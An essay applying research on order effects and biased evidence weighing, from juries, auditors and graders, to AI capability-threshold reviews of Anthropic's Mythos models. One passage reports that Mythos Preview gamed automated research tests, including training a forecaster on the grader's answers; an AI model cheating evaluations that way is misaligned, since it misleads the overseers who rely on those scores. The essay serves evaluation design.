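Under Bayes' rule, stating a belief gives no reason to change it. White, Wojciechowski and their colleagues explore an explanation that uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics, but not the physics. It represents a belief as an arrow and the verdicts "guilty" and "innocent" as two perpendicular axes. The probability of judging the suspect guilty is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the guilty axis. Evidence rotates the arrow, and stating a verdict moves it onto that verdict's axis.

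Suppose incriminating evidence has left the arrow 10 degrees past the guilty axis, on the side away from "innocent". Exonerating evidence then turns it 50 degrees toward "innocent":

no interim verdict: 40 degrees from guilty, and cos² 40° = 0.59

interim verdict of guilty: 50 degrees from guilty, and cos² 50° = 0.41

So the person who said "guilty" halfway ends up less convinced of guilt. This prediction depends on the arrow having gone past the axis. If it had stopped 10 degrees short, the final probability of guilt would be 0.25 without an interim verdict and 0.41 with one, the opposite effect. In the 2020 paper, White and colleagues found that Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model could also broadly account for the survey results, so the results can be explained without the quantum model.

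### How a leading conclusion bends new evidence

Once people favor one conclusion, they tend to interpret new evidence as supporting it. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* (Russo, 2018) calls this predecisional distortion of information. It violates the assumption behind Bayes' rule that the strength of new evidence does not depend on which conclusion the reader already favors.

The two invented test results from the first section, with likelihood ratios of 7/3 and 3/7, show what follows. A Bayesian reviewer who starts at even odds ends at 50 percent in either order. Now suppose that a reviewer who leans toward "crossed" treats the unfavorable result as 2/3 instead of 3/7, and that a reviewer who leans toward "not crossed" treats the favorable result as 3/2 instead of 7/3:

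favorable result first: 7/3 × 2/3 = 14/9, or 61 percent

unfavorable result first: 3/7 × 3/2 = 9/14, or 39 percent

The reviewers' final judgments are 22 points apart, and each leans toward the result that reviewer saw first. This is a primacy effect, even though both reviewers multiplied correctly.

*Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (American Psychological Association, 2001) describes the best-known test with jurors, in which the psychologists Kurt Carlson and J. Edward Russo gave 248 students and 148 prospective jurors packets of evidence from mock trials. After each item, participants marked which side it favored, which verdict they were leaning toward and how confident they were that this verdict would win. Although the students had first watched a court video telling them not to reach hasty conclusions, 75 percent of them showed some distortion in favor of the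 leading verdict, as did 85 percent of the prospective jurors. Random variation alone would put about half of people in that category, so these percentages overstate how common the bias was. But the prospective jurors distorted the evidence about twice as much as the students did, and distortion grew with confidence in the leading verdict.

An early lead can also change the final choice. Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006), in *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, had people choose between two restaurants, one of which was worse by their own earlier ratings. When the presentation was even, 41 percent chose the worse restaurant. Two weeks later, the same people saw the information in an order that began with points in the worse restaurant's favor, and 62 percent chose it. They were just as confident as before.

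People who distort evidence seem unable to notice it. Russo reports that after researchers explain the bias to participants, the participants' estimates of how much they have just distorted the evidence are almost unrelated to the actual amount. In one set of experiments, paying people for accuracy made the distortion worse, apparently because the prospect of money put them in a good mood. Groups showed no distortion while their members disagreed, but they distorted evidence considerably more than individuals did once everyone leaned the same way. The same may happen in a capability review when colleagues comment on a draft they already find persuasive.

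A company's staff may lean toward a verdict before the first test. They may expect a model to be dangerous because of signs during training, or expect it to be safe because the previous model was. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found that people distorted information both when they arrived with a preference and when they developed one along the way.

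Researchers have found distortion among auditors, physicians and other professionals, though none of these studies involved capability reviews. The size of the distortion is also hard to determine. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (2016) examines how the response scale affects measured distortion in medical diagnosis. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), which compares ways for juries to reach verdicts, notes that distortion is more likely when evidence is open to several interpretations. Much capability evidence is ambiguous in this way. For example, Mythos 5's lower score on a virology task could reflect weaker knowledge or just shorter answers.

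### Why the two effects can point in opposite directions

In the Polish experiment, people who gave an interim rating reacted more strongly to the evidence that came next. In the juror experiments, people also stated their leaning as they went along, but they interpreted new evidence to favor that leaning. One likely reason for the difference is that the Polish booklets presented the opposing evidence in a single block, which could reverse a person's opinion at once. Russo notes that a sufficiently strong item can put the other option ahead, after which people distort new evidence in that option's favor. When opposing evidence arrives in small pieces, mixed with supporting evidence, a reader can explain each piece away.

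The two effects can also occur together, because a person may interpret a late result as supporting their early view more than it does and still give it too much weight. That would fit Qiao and Lagnado's experiment, in which mock jurors who judged guilt after every piece of evidence showed a recency effect.

The number of interim verdicts may also affect the final one. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by James Yearsley and Emmanuel Pothos, in which people who judged guilt or innocence more often were less likely to change their initial belief. A company that records a tentative determination every week might therefore stop changing it. If the company records only one and then gets a series of contrary results, its staff might overreact to them. No study has directly tested either prediction in a capability review.

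### The same cases given to AI models

AI models select and summarize some of the evidence that reviewers read. In April, Anthropic used Claude to find and summarize examples of Mythos Preview's failures at research work in internal reports, and people then checked the examples. Order effects in AI models could therefore affect a review before any person forms a view.

Bessis and colleagues gave the six Polish cases, translated into English, to two OpenAI models, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Each model gave 720 final ratings under the basic instructions. Every trial was a fresh session, so the model had no memory of earlier cases.

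| Average final rating of guilt, 1 to 10 | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, with interim rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, with interim rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, with interim rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

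Both models showed a recency effect, but it was much smaller in GPT-5.2. The interim rating also affected GPT-4o differently than it did people. It raised GPT-4o's final rating of guilt in both orders, by 0.70 points when the exonerating evidence came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating evidence did. In GPT-5.2, it raised the final rating by 0.33 points when the incriminating evidence came last and made almost no difference when the exonerating evidence did. The models may have anchored on the number they had already given.

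The researchers then tried three sets of instructions meant to reduce these effects. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, another told it to take its time and reason carefully, and the third also told it to be ready to justify its rating. The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points but made no reliable difference to GPT-5.2's. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by 0.39 points. No set of instructions removed the order effect in either model.

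Bessis and colleagues had the models answer with only a number, without writing out their reasoning, because written reasoning would have added interim judgments. A grader that explains its score step by step might do better or worse. Reversing the evidence also changes where each part sits in the prompt, so the experiment cannot separate sensitivity to sequence from sensitivity to position.

The same paper cites two studies from 2023 in which language models' answers to multiple-choice questions also depended on where each option appeared. Position could similarly affect an AI grader that compares two research plans, or one that scores a long transcript with a failure near the end. If the same grader scores hundreds of transcripts and consistently gives late material too much weight, its errors will not average out, as different people's errors might.

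### Stopping after a clean result

An early result can also determine how much evidence anyone collects. If automated tests show no sign that the model has crossed the threshold and the company then skips trials with people, those test results can become the main evidence.

Individuals also seem to look for less evidence when they are more certain. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (2022) reports that physicians who were more certain of their first diagnosis asked for less further information, saw more support for it in what they received and changed their minds less often. This is a correlation, and some of them may have had good reason to be certain. But the physicians also changed their diagnosis less often when a list of suggestions included the most likely diagnosis than when it did not. The paper warns that seeing a favored diagnosis on such a list may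 make physicians less open to others.

The cost of stopping early depends on how accurate the tests are. Suppose a company has four independent tests. Each catches a real crossing 80 percent of the time, and each gives a false alarm for 10 percent of models below the threshold. If the company stops when the first test is clean, it misses 20 percent of real crossings. If it runs all four and treats any alarm as a crossing, it misses only those that every test misses:

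0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16 percent

The drawback is more false alarms. Of the models below the threshold, 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴) trigger at least one alarm across the four tests.

| Rule | Real crossings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Run one test and accept its result | 20% | 10% |
| Run all four and act on any alarm | 0.16% | 34% |
| Run all four and act on two or more alarms | 2.7% | 5.2% |

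A rule that requires alarms from two of four tests catches more real crossings and raises fewer false alarms than a single test, though it costs more. The order of the tests doesn't affect the verdict under this rule, because only the number of alarms matters. If the company relies only on the first test it runs, the verdict depends heavily on which test that is. For example, if it runs the cheapest test first and that test catches only 60 percent of real crossings, the company misses the other 40 percent.

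These figures are too optimistic, because capability tests are not independent. They often share the same model snapshot, software tools, prompting style and team, with the same blind spots. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), even those that could handle a million. The corrected scores did not change any earlier determination, but such a bug can lower scores on several tests at once.

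To see how much a shared fault matters, suppose that one makes all four tests come back clean for 10 percent of models above the threshold. Each test can still catch 80 percent of crossings overall if it catches 89 percent of the remaining ones. Together, the four tests then miss:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11⁴ = 0.10, or 10 percent

That is about 60 times the figure for independent tests, even though each test is individually as accurate as before. False alarms also overlap, so fewer than 34 percent of models below the threshold would trigger one. Trials with people can catch faults that automated tests share, which is a reason to run them. But these trials are not fully independent if automated results help determine which snapshot people test.

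### Questioning only the unwelcome answers

Follow-up questions can distort a result when only people who gave one answer are asked them, even if each question is fair. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Five say yes and 15 say no, but one in five answers on each side rests on a misunderstanding that a conversation would clear up. Talking to everyone would change one yes to no and three noes to yes, for a total of seven yeses. Talking only to the five who said yes would correct one real mistake but leave four yeses, which is further from the right total than the original five.

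Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview in April. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50 percent chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic wrote that it suspected "those numbers would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had at the previous release, but it did not hold one this time and published the original answers.

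Anthropic does not say whether the earlier dialogue included people who had given skeptical answers. If it included only people who had said yes, the number of yes answers could hardly have risen. But those people may have been more likely to misunderstand the question, perhaps because they had an easier job in mind, and in that case a drop would be a genuine correction. Finding out would require questioning both groups. With only 18 respondents, one changed answer moves the result by nearly 6 percentage points.

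Anthropic based its April determination on automated research more on its staff's daily experience with the model than on the survey. The model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. But Anthropic applied a similar asymmetry to its measure of the speed of AI progress. If capabilities are not improving faster than before, the company is reasonably sure that AI is not accelerating its research. If they are, it investigates whether AI is the cause. Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend, and the company attributed them to factors other than AI.

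This procedure is logical, because progress can accelerate for many reasons besides AI. But treating the reassuring result as final is risky, since Anthropic itself calls such trends highly noisy, and noise can hide an acceleration as easily as it can create a false one. There is also a risk that a starting hypothesis will bias how people judge the evidence. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe research in which people who started by hypothesizing that a suspect was guilty considered incriminating evidence more reliable than exonerating evidence.

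The danger grows if a company keeps testing after each alarm and accepts the first clean result. With the four independent tests above, a model that has crossed stays flagged only if every test catches it:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, or 41 percent

The company would miss the other 59 percent, nearly three times as many as with a single test. It would have almost no false alarms, so the process could look very reliable to the people running it.

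One-sided checking can also be justified. On the automated research tests, Anthropic had people check every top-scoring attempt by Mythos Preview, and the model had found new ways to cheat. In one task, it trained a forecasting model on the answers that the grader would use. Checking only the best attempts can lower a score but not raise it. But Anthropic also screened all attempts automatically for problems such as faulty tools, which can make a model look weaker.

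In its automated weapons tests, Anthropic paid extra attention to the model's failures. Staff rewrote the prompts to overcome them and reported the highest score from any snapshot. These choices make the scores more likely to overstate the model's typical performance, which is the safer error when testing whether it has crossed a threshold.

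## What experiments with auditors found

Auditors regularly make a decision that resembles a capability determination. As part of an audit, they judge whether the company is likely to stay in business for roughly another year, which accountants call the going-concern judgment. An auditor with serious doubts must disclose them in the audit report, but otherwise can issue a clean report. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how the order of evidence affects this judgment.

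The evidence often conflicts. Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez (2005), in *El modelo de revisión de creencias como aproximación psicológica a la formación*, tested Spanish auditors with a fictional brewer whose short-term debts exceeded its short-term assets. Its losses had grown by 47 percent in a year, but its operating losses had shrunk by 39 percent. The auditors had to weigh this evidence to judge the brewer's prospects of survival, much as Anthropic's staff had to weigh the generalist teams' win against the flawed attack plans.

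Both decisions have only a few possible outcomes. The company being audited wants a clean report, and the developer usually wants to release its model. Written standards guide both decisions but leave a lot to judgment. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, note that auditing standards require auditors to consider both signs of trouble and anything that might offset them. Like Anthropic's procedures, the standards generally don't specify the order in which to process the evidence. The division of labor is also similar, since some auditors gather evidence over time and others review the finished file.

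Auditors work for an outside firm, whereas an officer of Anthropic makes the final determination on its models. Auditors can also find out whether they were right, because a company either survives the year or fails. Rosman, Seol and Biggs (1999), in *The effect of stage of development and financial health on auditor decision*, could therefore score auditors for accuracy. The more accurate ones consulted fewer items and looked at nonfinancial information earlier. Nobody can yet score capability reviewers this way. But auditors may have less practice with difficult cases than one would expect. The Spanish auditors averaged 16 years in the profession but said going-concern problems came up only occasionally.

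Auditors also face lawsuits. Fargher and Jiang, in *Changes in the audit environment and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions*, describe how litigation, insurance costs and regulatory scrutiny increased after several large companies collapsed between 2000 and 2002. If the threat of lawsuits makes auditors more careful, order effects could be larger among people who judge AI models than among auditors.

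### Recency among working auditors

Ashton and Ashton began this line of research in 1988 with five experiments in simplified audit settings. Both the order of the evidence and how it was presented affected how auditors revised their beliefs.

*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, 1990) reports four experiments that used more detailed cases with 251 experienced auditors. Order made no significant difference when the evidence was all favorable or all unfavorable, as the belief-adjustment model predicts. The other two experiments mixed favorable and unfavorable evidence, one with two items and the other with four. With two items, only auditors who gave a judgment after each item showed recency, but with four, auditors who judged once at the end showed it too.

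Koch and colleagues measured the effect of evidence order in 253 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in Germany. The case came from a real audit of a company in financial trouble. Participants read the background and financial statements, estimated the chance that the company would continue for another twelve months, and then received new evidence, half favorable and half unfavorable. In the first experiment, they revised their estimate after each of four items. The average estimate rose from 55.0 to 63.4 percent when the favorable items came last and fell from 52.7 to 48.7 percent when the unfavorable items came last. In the second experiment, participants read eight longer items and gave one new estimate at the end.

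In the Spanish experiment, participants saw four items of evidence and gave an estimate after each. They all started with the same information, including outside experts' estimate that the brewer had a 45 percent chance of survival.

| Participants | Evidence | Judgment | Gap between the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 German auditors | 4 items | After each item | 12.4 points |
| 92 German auditors | 8 longer items | Once at the end | 11.7 points |
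| 81 Spanish auditors | 4 items | After each item | 22.5 points |
| 104 Spanish postgraduates in auditing | 4 items | After each item | 32.5 points |

The German figures compare how much estimates changed, and the Spanish figures compare final estimates. Fourteen percent of the Spanish auditors who were mailed the questionnaire returned a usable one, so those who took part may not be typical.

The second row matters most for capability reviews, because an executive who reads a finished report and decides once is in a similar position to those 92 auditors, who averaged 13 years of experience. In Qiao and Lagnado's mock trial, people who judged the evidence in two batches showed no significant order effect. The German result suggests that judging evidence together can still produce an order effect when the material is long and detailed. It doesn't show that judging once is as risky as judging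 repeatedly, because the two German experiments also differed in the number and length of the items.

Some of this recency may be reasonable, because a reader of undated evidence might assume that the last items are the latest news about the company and deserve more weight. *“Order Effects” Revisited* distinguishes this response to chronology from a response to reading order, and reports recency among auditors who read undated evidence. Readers could also mistake reading order for chronology in a capability report that doesn't identify the date and model snapshot behind each result.

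Researchers disagree about which kind of evidence moves auditors more. Ashton and Ashton found that evidence against an auditor's current belief had more influence. Bamber, Ramsay and Tubbs (1997), in *An examination of the descriptive validity of the belief-adjustment model and alternative*, found that auditors were more sensitive to evidence that confirmed their initial hypothesis. Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez found no significant difference. In the second German experiment, the average estimate fell by 10.9 points when the bad news came last but rose by only 0.8 points when the good news did. A tendency to take bad news more seriously could explain this asymmetry. A capability reviewer with a similar tendency would lean toward "crossed" whatever the order, in addition to any order effect.

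### When a changed belief changes the opinion

Companies act on the auditor's report, so it matters whether the order of evidence changes the report as well as the probability estimate behind it. Two experiments from 1992, both described by Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez, had different results. Asare asked auditors to estimate the client's chance of survival and choose which report to issue. Those who read the unfavorable evidence last were more likely to choose a qualified report, which discloses a reservation. Messier instead asked auditors how likely they were to issue a qualified report. Order affected their estimates of the company's chance of survival, but not how likely they were to qualify the report.

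Participants in the Spanish experiment chose between issuing a clean report, issuing a qualified report, and declining to give an opinion because the company's future was too uncertain.

| Participants and last evidence | Clean report | Qualified report | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors, favorable last | 4 | 34 | 1 |
| Auditors, unfavorable last | 1 | 36 | 5 |
| Postgraduates, favorable last | 13 | 44 | 5 |
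| Postgraduates, unfavorable last | 1 | 29 | 12 |

Most auditors chose a qualified report in either order, even though the average estimate of survival was 51 percent in one order and 29 percent in the other. Auditors who read the unfavorable evidence last gave slightly more severe opinions, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers combined two versions of the questionnaire that worded the question differently. Order mattered more for the postgraduates. About a fifth of those who read the favorable evidence last would have issued a clean report, compared with one in 42 of those who read it first.

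The brewer's finances were so poor that 76 of the 81 auditors had reservations, so even a large shift in belief changed few verdicts. Order would probably not change the determination for a model far below a capability threshold either. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 and novel weapons was much closer, so a shift of 12 points could have mattered more. A developer that wants to know whether order affects its reviewers should ask them for a probability as well as a verdict, because their beliefs can change substantially while their verdicts stay the same.

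Order can also affect the standard that auditors apply. In *Order Effects And The Audit Materiality Revision Choice*, Brown studied how willing auditors were to change the materiality threshold after finishing their main audit work. This threshold is the size at which an error in the accounts becomes important, so raising it can turn an important error into an unimportant one. Brown found recency in these choices among both the least and the most experienced auditors. Reviewers could similarly adjust a capability threshold. A reviewer who has just read reassuring evidence might adopt a stricter idea of what it means to "substitute" for scarce experts, and so conclude that the model falls short. Fixing the interpretation before reading the results would prevent this.

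### What experience does and doesn't change

Some experiments suggest that experience makes auditors less prone to recency effects. In *Recency effects in belief revision*, Messier and Tubbs (1994) found a smaller effect with experience and argued that experienced people are more confident in their initial opinion, so they react less to each new item. That confidence could also make them slow to respond to evidence that should change their minds.

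Other experiments found no benefit from experience. *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing* reports recency among 57 auditors judging a company's internal controls, and the effect was no smaller among the more experienced auditors. Pietsch and Messier describe a study by Arnold and colleagues (2000) in which auditors received a heavy load of information and experience did not reduce recency. *Belief Revision in Accounting*, a literature review by Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), concludes that experience and knowledge generally fail to reduce recency in accounting and sometimes increase it.

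The kind of experience may matter. In Koch and colleagues' first experiment, which used a case about a steel company, experience with the steel industry significantly reduced recency, but general audit experience did not. They note that this agrees with a 1996 experiment by Trotman and Wright on task-specific experience and task complexity. A familiar task takes less effort, which leaves more attention for considering all the evidence together. However, Koch and colleagues tested several background characteristics, so one could have appeared helpful by chance. None made a significant difference in their second experiment, which used more and longer items.

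The Spanish results are ambiguous about whether experience reduces the order effect. The effect was 10 points larger among postgraduates than among auditors, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance, according to a calculation from the published averages and spreads. Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez concluded that experience did not explain the judgments, but they tested whether it raised or lowered estimates overall, not whether it narrowed the gap between the two orders.

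For capability reviews, the most relevant experience would be judging several models against the same threshold with similar tests. This experience is hard to get because the thresholds and tests keep changing. Years spent in biology or AI research are closer to general audit experience, for which the evidence of benefit is weaker.

Experience may protect professionals from a client's influence but not from order effects. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, asked tax professionals about tax treatments that the rules left ambiguous, and varied both the order of the information and what the client wanted. Order affected the experienced professionals but the client's preference did not, and the reverse was true for the inexperienced ones. An experienced reviewer who resists pressure to approve a model could therefore still be swayed by the order of the evidence.

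### Having to explain the judgment

If recency comes from taking mental shortcuts, people who put in more effort should show less of it. *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* (Kennedy, 1993) tested this idea by asking auditors and MBA students to assess whether a company would survive, and making some of them answerable for their judgments. Some participants answered anonymously. Others had to sign their questionnaires and were told that a committee would examine their answers and could ask them to justify each decision. Some of them were told this before reading the evidence, and others after reading it but before giving their judgment.

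The students showed recency when they answered anonymously but not when they were accountable. The auditors showed no recency in either case, so the experiment couldn't show whether accountability removes it in professionals. Kennedy suggested that auditors might be careful even when anonymous because they are used to justifying themselves at work.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the German auditors were not protected. Koch and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the material made the difference. Kennedy's task had eight items of evidence totaling about 106 words, with no background information. The second experiment by Koch and colleagues also had eight items, but they totaled about 580 words and came with a detailed case. Capability reports are much longer still, so a professional habit of careful work may not be enough to protect reviewers of AI models.

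A Korean experiment, *The Effect of Auditors' Accountability on Going Concern Judgements and Reporting* (Heo, 2006), also found similar recency effects under high and low accountability, although a review step reduced them.

Having professionals write down their reasons has produced better results. In an experiment by Cushing and Ahlawat (1996), described by Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez, half of the auditors were told to draft a memo for the firm's partners explaining whether they would qualify the report. These auditors showed no significant recency, while the others showed strong recency. The requirement might have worked because writing made the auditors reconsider the evidence, or because they expected partners to read the memo. The experiment didn't test which explanation is right.

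Anthropic's experts already write up their findings for colleagues, so they may have some of this protection, but the timing could limit it. In *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task*, Ricchiute (1998) studied a realistic procedure in which an auditor makes an initial decision before documenting the evidence. Someone who writes at that point may remember and select material that fits the decision. A capability expert who drafts an assessment after watching results come in for weeks is in much the same position.

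Self-review may be the easiest remedy. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, found recency in the going-concern judgments of staff auditors, the junior members of an audit team, and eliminated it by having them do a simple review of their own work. Auditors who did this were also less likely to choose a report that conflicted with their stated belief about the company. Ashton and Kennedy considered self-review extremely easy to add to an ordinary audit. It would be just as easy to add to a capability review, though nobody has shown that it works on evidence collected over several weeks.

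Extra effort doesn't correct every bias. Kennedy distinguished recency from the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside something one already knows, and found that accountability did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either students or auditors. Similarly, asking capability reviewers to justify their judgments might make them reread the early evidence, but it probably wouldn't let them judge a new result as if they had never seen the previous ones.

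Some people may also put in more effort without being asked. Koch and colleagues gave auditors a questionnaire about professional skepticism, including how much they question evidence and postpone judgment. In the first experiment, the order effect was 16.5 points among auditors who scored low on these traits and 7.6 points among those who scored high, but the statistical evidence linking skepticism to a smaller order effect was weak. In the second experiment, skeptical auditors reported thinking harder about the case, and there was weak evidence that thinking harder reduced recency. These results are too uncertain to justify choosing capability reviewers by questionnaire.

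### Groups and second readers

Groups of auditors have sometimes avoided recency when individuals did not. Pietsch and Messier describe a 1999 experiment in which Ahlawat found recency in individual auditors but not in groups. *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments* (Ahlawat and Fogarty, 2003) reports the same result for experienced auditors from the five largest firms. The groups' judgments were also less extreme than the individuals'.

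Averaging can't explain this, because if everyone in a group reads the bad news last and lowers their estimate by 12 points too much, the group's average will also be 12 points too low. The members must have corrected one another, or remembered more of the evidence together than any of them did alone. Pietsch and Messier favor the second kind of explanation, that groups can process more information and have less need for shortcuts.

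Groups don't always remove order effects, which persisted in another experiment where audit seniors had help from a group. Ahlawat and Fogarty's groups were also more confident than individuals, but that doesn't necessarily mean their judgment was better. A panel of capability reviewers might handle the order of evidence well but still distort the evidence to favor a conclusion they all already share, as the groups in Russo's research did.

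Colleagues who comment on a finished draft are more like an audit manager reviewing a subordinate's work than like the groups in these experiments. Messier and Tubbs tested reviews of judgments that already contained a recency effect, and found only weak support for their prediction that the reviewer's experience would affect the outcome. Ashton and Kennedy warn that a staff auditor's bias can pass into a senior auditor's decision, because the senior relies on the staff auditor's judgments and documentation. The same could happen when Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reads an analysis by someone who saw the most striking result last.

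People can also give more weight to a test's results if they ran the test themselves. *Does performing other audit tasks affect going-concern judgments?* reports an experiment in which all the audit seniors received identical information, but some had first carried out another audit task on the same company. Those seniors judged the company's prospects more favorably if the facts in that task reflected well on it, and less favorably if they reflected badly. Doing the task had apparently drawn their attention to those facts.

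This finding probably applies to capability reviews, because the people who know most about a model usually know it through particular tests. A biologist who supervised the crop disease exercise might give the generalist teams' win more weight than a colleague who supervised the attack-planning trial would. Showing both the same final report would not necessarily remove the difference, since the audit seniors differed even though they had the same information.

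### Why the experiments disagree

Trotman and Wright (2000) described the results of auditing experiments as mixed, and two studies in the same journal issue also disagreed. Arnold and colleagues found a recency effect, meaning that later evidence had more influence on judgments. Monroe and Ng, in *An examination of order effects in auditors' inherent risk assessments*, found no order effect when 70 auditors judged inherent risk, which is the risk of errors in a company's accounts before its internal controls are considered.

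The amount of material explains part of the disagreement between studies. Auditors showed no recency effect with Kennedy's short items or when Tubbs and colleagues asked for one judgment on two items, but they did when the items were longer or more numerous. This fits the belief-adjustment model, which predicts recency in complex tasks. It also suggests that a remedy that works on a short case can fail on a long one, because the longer material uses up the extra effort the remedy prompts.

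Most researchers have also varied only one factor at a time. Kahle and colleagues criticize this because the effect of experience may depend on the amount of information, and the effect of accountability may depend on both. An experiment with only inexperienced people and simple evidence can make accountability look effective in general.

Chance would produce some disagreement between experiments even if they all measured the same effect. Suppose order shifts the average judgment by 12 points and individual judgments have a standard deviation of 20 points, about what Koch and colleagues observed. An experiment that divides 70 auditors into two equal groups would miss the effect about 30 percent of the time. A single null result from a study of that size is therefore weak evidence that a profession, or a company's review team, is free of recency effects.

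Time pressure could also make the results differ. Pietsch and Messier propose that moderate pressure reduces recency by making people concentrate, while severe pressure brings it back by overloading them. When they reviewed the literature in 2017, nobody had tested how time pressure changes order effects in auditors. Researchers have published few experiments on order in auditing since. *Investigating the Effect of the Order of Providing Information on the Judgment* (2023), from the University of Mazandaran in Iran, considers order, experience and limited time together in going-concern judgments.

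Clients can create this pressure deliberately. Pietsch and Messier cite interviews in which employees of audited companies said they could leave auditors less time by setting earlier deadlines or delaying evidence. An AI developer has similar power over outside reviewers, because it decides when to send them its results. If it sends the most reassuring results shortly before the deadline, the reviewers will read them last and have little time to reconsider the rest.

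## How earlier models change the judgment of the next one

Reviewers judge models one after another, so the order of the models can matter as well as the order of the evidence about each one. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic recorded determinations on Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The people who judged the later models had just finished judging an earlier one.

A contrast effect makes people judge a case lower after a strong one and higher after a weak one. An assimilation effect makes them judge a case as closer to the one before it. Reviewers who had just assessed an outstanding model would underrate a mediocre one under contrast and overrate it under assimilation.

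People also tend to expect a run of identical outcomes to end, which psychologists call the gambler's fallacy. A fair coin that has landed heads three times is still as likely to land heads as tails. A grader with the same intuition might hesitate to pass a fourth paper after passing three, even though the first three have no bearing on the fourth.

Contrast and the gambler's fallacy are hard to tell apart in records of decisions, since both make a rejection more likely after an approval. But they differ in how the quality of the previous case affects the next decision. Suppose one applicant easily earns approval and another barely does. Contrast would lower the next applicant's chances more after the stronger applicant, whereas the gambler's fallacy would lower them equally after either one.

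A company that has recorded "not crossed" for many models in a row has good reason to expect the run to end, because models keep improving. The gambler's fallacy is more of a risk for people who grade a batch of unrelated attempts by the same model.

Whether contrast or assimilation occurs seems to depend partly on how similar the cases appear. In *Olympic Medals as Fruits of Comparison?* (2006), Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner had gymnastics judges score a routine after watching a better or worse one. Scores moved toward the earlier gymnast's level when the judges believed both gymnasts came from the same country, and away from it when they believed the countries differed. Similarly, reviewers might assimilate Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5 because of the shared name, but contrast Mythos 5 with a model from another product line.

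### Marking one paper after another

The largest study of order in grading is *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023). It uses about 30 million records from Canvas, the system a large American public university used to collect and mark assignments, and analyzes about 10 million of them in detail. On average, papers in positions 50 to 60 of a grader's queue received marks 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten. If marks follow a bell curve, that drop would move a paper from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.

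Graders also wrote more negative and less polite comments on later papers, even when the marks were the same. Students questioned or disputed the later marks more often, which suggests that graders had become less accurate as well as stricter. However, the increase was less than half a percentage point, and the researchers identified disputes by searching students' comments for words such as "regrade".

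Canvas lists students alphabetically by default, so the same students tend to be graded last. FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students* reports a resulting gap of 0.6 points out of 100 between students with early and late surnames. When graders worked from Z to A, students with early surnames received the lower grades instead.

The study's main weakness is that nobody randomized the grading order. Pei and colleagues found the same decline in a group of assignments they call random, but the order in that group was random only with respect to surnames. Graders who left the most confusing papers until last would produce the same pattern without any bias. The researchers also dated each mark by its latest change, so a paper that a grader went back to counts as graded late. They adjusted for students' past grades and for how late each student submitted, but had no separate measure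 of each paper's quality. The reversal in the Z-to-A classes is stronger evidence, because it is hard to see why students with surnames early in the alphabet would write worse papers only in those classes.

Smaller studies have found no significant link between order and marks. One of them, by Goldbach and colleagues (2022), included only exams after the fiftieth in the queue, while the main analysis of the Canvas data covered queues of at most 60. The two studies therefore have few queue positions in common, and both findings could be true if marks fall over the first fifty papers and then level off.

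The Canvas result concerns a paper's position in the grading order, not the quality of the paper before it, so it isn't a contrast effect either. Better evidence of contrast comes from experiments in which researchers choose which essays come first. In *Contrast Effects in Evaluating Essays* (1982), Daly and Dickson-Markman found that people gave an average essay a lower mark after strong essays than after weak ones. Hales and Tokar had reported a similar effect in 1975.

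Both effects could occur when people grade many of a model's attempts in one sitting. A slow decline over fifty papers matters less in trials with human participants, where graders may mark only five or six plans. But one brilliant plan could still lower the next plan's mark.

### Interviews, courts, loans and baseball

People who make similar decisions for a living show related effects. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2021), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, studied interviews for admission and hiring. Interviewers rated a candidate lower when the other candidates they saw were better, and the candidate immediately before had an especially large influence. Limited places justify some comparison, but they don't justify giving the previous candidate extra weight. The schedule was close to random, so this study is less open to the main objection to the grading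 data. However, interviews have no answer key, so the quality of the previous candidate is itself a matter of judgment.

Pei and colleagues describe another study of high-stakes hiring. In it, Vives and colleagues (2021) found that candidates were less likely to pass after someone the evaluators had rated generously, an effect they call generosity erosion. It differs from contrast because evaluators are reacting to their own leniency, not to the previous candidate's quality.

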